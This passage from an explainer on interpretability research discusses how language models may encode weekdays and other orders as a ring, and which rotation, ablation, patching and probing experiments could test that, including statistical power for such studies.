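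The ring of dates that Tiblias and colleagues found is also relevant to deduction, because it appeared when models had to say who did something first. But those prompts stated every date, so a model could answer by comparing the dates, without chaining premises.

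## Which experiments tell these capacities apart?

No single experiment can tell these capacities apart. Changing the ring at the word "Monday" shows whether the model uses the ring, and patching activations between month questions and sums shows whether the model counts by rotating. To show that successor, compositional and deductive tasks share a ring, a researcher would have to intervene on it in all three. None of the studies so far has done this.

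### Four hypotheses and their predictions

A ring could be a *trace* of text statistics that doesn't affect the model's answers. It could be a *label* that later layers use to identify the item in the prompt before they count by some other method. It could be a *workspace*, where the model counts by moving a point around the ring. Or it could be a *shared order*, a single structure that the model uses for all three kinds of task. These hypotheses overlap. For example, a workspace also has to label the items, so evidence for a label isn't evidence against a workspace.

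The brackets in the table show whether published results agree or conflict with each prediction. "Open" means none of the studies so far settles it.

| Test | Trace | Label | Workspace | Shared order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate the ring by one item | No answer changes (conflicts) | All answers about the item change (agrees for counting) | Counting answers move by one item (agrees) | Answers change as predicted in all three tasks (open) |
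| Remove the ring's plane | No loss (open) | Loss on every question about the item (open) | Loss on counting only (open) | Loss on all three tasks, but not on spelling (open) |
| Patch from number prompts | No prediction | No prediction | A sum of 14 doesn't produce February (conflicts) | No prediction |
| Wrap-around | No prediction | No prediction | As easy as any other step (mixed) | Similar difficulty in all three tasks (open) |
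| Step backwards | No prediction | No prediction | As easy as stepping forwards (open) | Similar difficulty in all three tasks (open) |
| Use an invented order | A ring forms but doesn't help with counting (open) | No prediction | The model can count once the ring forms (open) | All three tasks improve together (open) |

The results on rotation come from Engels and colleagues, who moved the starting day to another day's point on the ring and replaced everything outside the ring with its average. A stricter test would rotate the ring and leave everything else alone:

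h′ = h + U(R − I)Uᵀ(h − m)

Here h is the activation at "Monday", m is the average over all seven days, and the two columns of U span the ring's plane. R rotates a point by 51.4 degrees, and I is the identity matrix.

This rotation would put the ring in conflict with the rest of the activation. Word statistics should also produce two smaller circles for the days of the week, on which one step forward is a turn of 102.9 or 154.3 degrees. Both would still represent Monday. If the answer shifted anyway, the model must be relying mainly on the ring. Rotating all three circles, each by its own angle, would show how much the smaller ones contribute.

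The smaller circles also make the effect of removing the ring harder to interpret. Each of them separates all seven days, so the model might do well without the ring even if it normally uses it. A drop in performance would be more informative, provided the researcher also tests something unrelated to order, such as which letter the word starts with. If the model fails that test too, the removal has damaged information about the word itself and not just its place in the week.

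Feucht and colleagues turned a sum of 14 into February in Llama-3.1-8B, the only model covered by the evidence from number prompts. This evidence conflicts with the idea of a workspace at the layer where the model combines the month and the number, but other models may work differently.

Llama-3.1-8B did much worse on weekday questions when the count wrapped around past Sunday, but those questions include all the counts of eight to fourteen days. For counts of up to seven days, the published totals imply that it answered 25 of 28 questions correctly when the count passed Sunday and 20 of 21 when it stayed within the week. Most of its weekday errors therefore came from the longer counts. On month questions, there is a real gap between counts that wrap around and counts that don't, even for counts of up to twelve months.

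The only evidence on stepping backwards is indirect, and comes from successor heads that favour later items. A fair test would compare backward and forward questions with the same answer, such as "two days before Wednesday" and "two days after Saturday", because a model may favour Monday regardless of the question. Rings do form for invented orders, but the studies so far don't test whether a model can count around a long one.

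### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe may succeed because it has learned the task, not because the model represents the answer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on more than their materials. Their check is a control task, in which every word gets a fixed random label. The model has no reason to encode these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. They then compute

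selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than MLP probes of similar accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the model really encodes the property.

Selectivity is a poor test for a ring of weekdays. With only seven days, a linear probe can fit a random arrangement about as easily as the calendar one, so selectivity would be close to zero whether or not the model has a ring.

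Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, which can only guess the most frequent label for a word it hasn't seen. This is a reason to test a weekday probe on days left out of its training, where a memoriser would fail.

Control tasks can also give misleading results. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, only about 20 points below its score on the real task. By this measure it was the least selective probe, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a model's representations can't contain information about random labels. If the label depends only on the word, a representation that identifies the word already contains the information needed to predict the label.

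More recent work adapts the controls to the shortcut a probe is most likely to take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a written chain of reasoning will give the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore gives all activations at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control. The average margin in area under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 0.5, was 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The equivalent control for a weekday probe would be to shuffle the day labels within each sentence template.

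### Patches that succeed through a dormant direction

Patching avoids some of these problems because it tests the model's output, but it can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen when a researcher patches only some directions of an activation.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for Friday and −1 for Monday, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for both days, but raising it makes the model answer as if the day were Friday. We patch from the Friday prompt into the Monday prompt along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. Friday's position along v is 0.71 and Monday's is −0.71, so the patch adds 1.41v, which is (1, 1). This changes Monday's activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the model answers as if the day were Friday.

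The patch changes the answer as intended, even though the model never used this direction to tell the days apart. The patched direction combines a *disconnected* direction, which separates the days but affects nothing, with a *dormant* one, which can affect the answer but is normally inactive.

Makelov and colleagues found such a case in GPT-2 when it completed sentences in which John gives something to Mary. One direction inside an MLP layer seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes very little.

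They expect the problem to be common among an MLP's neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, an MLP turns about 14,000 neuron activations into 4,096 numbers, so at least 10,000 independent directions don't affect its output. They consider the problem less likely in the residual stream, where Engels and colleagues and Feucht and colleagues patched.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". To detect an illusion, Makelov and colleagues remove the part of a direction that the next layer ignores and check whether the patch still works. Wu and colleagues apply this test to a toy network that copies its input x through three neurons with values x, 0 and x. The output is 0 times the first neuron, plus 2 times the second, plus the third.

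The third neuron clearly carries the signal, since patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. But if we first remove the ignored part of its direction, the output reaches only 1.8, so this test would lead us to rule out the only neuron that carries the signal.

Wu and colleagues also note that the disputed patches in GPT-2's MLP layers produced the predicted name at most 4.2% of the time, although the model solves 91.6% of the examples. Makelov and colleagues had measured how much the patches changed the difference between the two names' logits. Engels and colleagues also compared two logits when they patched the ring. A patch can raise Sunday's logit above Wednesday's without making Sunday the model's answer, so researchers should report both the logit difference and how often the model gives the predicted answer.

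### Searches that can fit the wrong algorithm

Distributed alignment search adds another risk because it searches for directions that make the patches succeed. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map between activations and an algorithm's variables is unrestricted, almost any algorithm fits any network that solves the task. The proof mainly assumes that different inputs give different activations and that some activation produces each possible output.

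The problem shown by the proof also appeared in experiments. On the task about who gave something to whom, flexible non-linear maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% even in randomly initialised language models, which couldn't do the task at all.

The same study suggests using linear maps, because they came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model, and their success roughly followed the model's accuracy during training. It also suggests testing the maps on names that hadn't appeared in training, since the non-linear maps failed that test. In a task about months, researchers could learn the directions from questions about nine months and test them on the other three.

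Requiring the map to be linear still allows for a ring, because a linear map can pick out the plane the ring lies in. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) wrote in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that they knew of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable had turned out to need a non-linear map.

But linear maps can also find a variable that the model doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe how a map can combine a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. They trained such a map on Pythia-1B to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural, although English has no such rule.

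Their other example is closer to counting. If a model adds 27 and 64 by adding the digits separately and carrying a one, removing the carry should change its answer from 91 to 81. Ordinary rotation maps had not revealed a carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers also allowed the map to stretch and skew two of the rotated dimensions, they found directions that in many cases changed the answer as predicted.

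The model doesn't seem to need these directions. Removing their plane lowered its accuracy on two-digit sums from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% (± 0.13). Sutter and colleagues caution that models can compensate for a missing part, so a small loss doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the part.

They also suggest diagnosing the problem by moving prompts to many points in the learned plane and mapping the outputs. For a genuine variable, such as whether a subject is singular, prompts already lie in the region that produces the matching output. For the false carry variable, the direction that separated sums with a carry from those without was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer by ten.

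Replacing a whole activation avoids the risk because it requires no learned directions. Feucht and colleagues did this at the last token in layer 15. For example, they patched from "two days after Monday" into "five days after Thursday". If this transfers the number of steps, the model should answer Saturday, two days after Thursday. Such patches produced the expected answer 81% of the time, which is good evidence that the number of steps has reached the last token by layer 15.

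This method couldn't isolate the starting day at the last token, probably because the number of steps arrives there first. The claim that the two inputs are still separate just before the layer 18 MLP therefore depends more on the learned directions.

### Double dissociations and shared losses

To test whether two tasks depend on different parts of a model, researchers can look for a double dissociation, an idea from neuropsychology. Suppose that removing the weekday ring lowers successor accuracy from 95% to 50% but deductive accuracy only from 80% to 78%. This could be either because the tasks use different parts of the model or because the successor task is more sensitive to damage. If removing certain attention heads instead has the opposite effect, lowering deductive accuracy to 55% but successor accuracy only to 94%, a difference in sensitivity can't easily explain both results.

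The two ablations by Russin and colleagues in Qwen3-32B form a double dissociation of this kind. They separate recalling an order from working one out, but they don't involve a ring.

A double dissociation shows that each of two tasks depends on something the other doesn't need. The tasks may still share a lot, including how the model represents the items.

If one ablation harms both tasks, it may have removed a representation of order that both tasks use. But it could also have stopped the model from recognising "Monday", or disrupted the model in general. Removing random directions that carry as much variance would help to rule out general disruption, and asking for the word's first letter would test whether the model still recognises the word.

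A specific change in the model's answers is better evidence than a drop in accuracy across tasks. A weekday question has six wrong answers, and general damage to the model is unlikely to consistently produce the one that a rotation predicts, especially in several tasks.

### A proposed experiment

The following design is a proposal, not published work. It uses three sets of seven items: the weekdays, seven invented words in a ring, and seven invented words in an open chain.

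The prompt lists which item follows which, as in "wug comes right after dax". It repeats these links in random order for several hundred tokens, since rings of invented words take about that long to appear. The ring has seven links and the chain has six, so the chain's prompt also includes a filler sentence as long as a link. Each prompt puts the invented words in a new order. Some weekday prompts include the links and others omit them, to show how much the model relies on memory.

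All three sets have the same kinds of question. The successor questions require only one stated link, so a model could answer them by copying. The multi-step questions ask for the item two to six steps ahead, which gives 35 combinations of starting item and step count. On the chain, 15 of these have an answer and the other 20 run past the end. On the ring, those 20 wrap around, so they test whether the model has learned that the ring closes and the chain doesn't.

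Because "before" has no fixed meaning on a ring, a deduction question can name a starting point: "Starting from dax and going forwards, which comes first, fep or tove?" No single link gives the answer if both options are two to five steps from the start and aren't next to each other. The limit is five because, on a ring, the item six steps ahead is linked directly to the start. Seven items allow 14 such questions that don't pass the end of the chain, counting both orders of the options, and all three sets can use them.

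The main intervention rotates the ring at the starting item in the question. The table shows what a shared order predicts for weekdays.

| Question | Normal answer | After rotating by one day | After rotating by three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which day comes right after Monday? | Tuesday | Wednesday | Friday |
| Which day comes two days after Monday? | Wednesday | Thursday | Saturday |
| Starting from Monday and going forwards, which comes first, Wednesday or Saturday? | Wednesday | Wednesday | Saturday |
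| Which letter does "Monday" start with? | M | M | M |

Rotating the ring by one day, from Monday to Tuesday, should change both counting answers but not the deductive one, because Wednesday still comes before Saturday when we start from Tuesday. Rotating it by three days, to Thursday, should change all three, because Saturday now comes first. If the first-letter answer also changes, to T for Tuesday or Thursday, the ring is a general label for the word, and the tasks may have nothing else in common.

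The chain has no ring to rotate, so the researcher would move the starting item along its curve instead. If this works as well as rotating the invented ring, the tasks depend on an order but not on a closed loop.

Two ablations would then test for a double dissociation. One removes the plane of the ring, or of the chain's curve, and the other removes attention heads that read the stated links. The researcher should choose those heads by their effect on separate prompts, because a head's attention pattern is a poor guide to whether the model's answer depends on it.

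Guessing gives one right answer in seven on the counting questions and one in two on the deductive ones, so raw scores aren't comparable. A simple correction is

(accuracy − guessing rate) / (1 − guessing rate)

With this correction, 64% on a counting task and 79% on a deductive task both come to 0.58.

### How many questions are enough?

Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the 49 weekday prompts correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31, but 49 prompts are too few to show which model is better at counting days in general. The 95% confidence intervals are about 45% to 72% for Llama and 49% to 75% for Mistral. If the true accuracies differed by the same four percentage points, a test would need about 2,200 independent questions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

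The same problem affects the comparison of weekday questions with and without wrap-around. For counts of up to seven days, 25 of 28 answers were correct when the count ran past Sunday (interval about 73% to 96%), and 20 of 21 were correct when it stayed within the week (about 77% to 99%). Wrapping around may lower accuracy slightly or not at all.

Large effects need far fewer questions, and about 30 per condition give an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 90% to 60%. But a double dissociation also requires showing that an ablation leaves accuracy on one of the tasks nearly unchanged, and finding no significant change in a small test doesn't show that. If accuracy is about 90% both before and after the ablation, measuring the change to within five percentage points takes about 280 separate questions in each condition.

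Weekdays can't supply that many independent questions, because there are only 49 combinations of a starting day and a count from one to seven. Rewording the questions produces more prompts, but a model that fails on one wording may well fail on another for the same reason. Seven invented words avoid this limit because they can be arranged into 720 different rings and 5,040 different chains.
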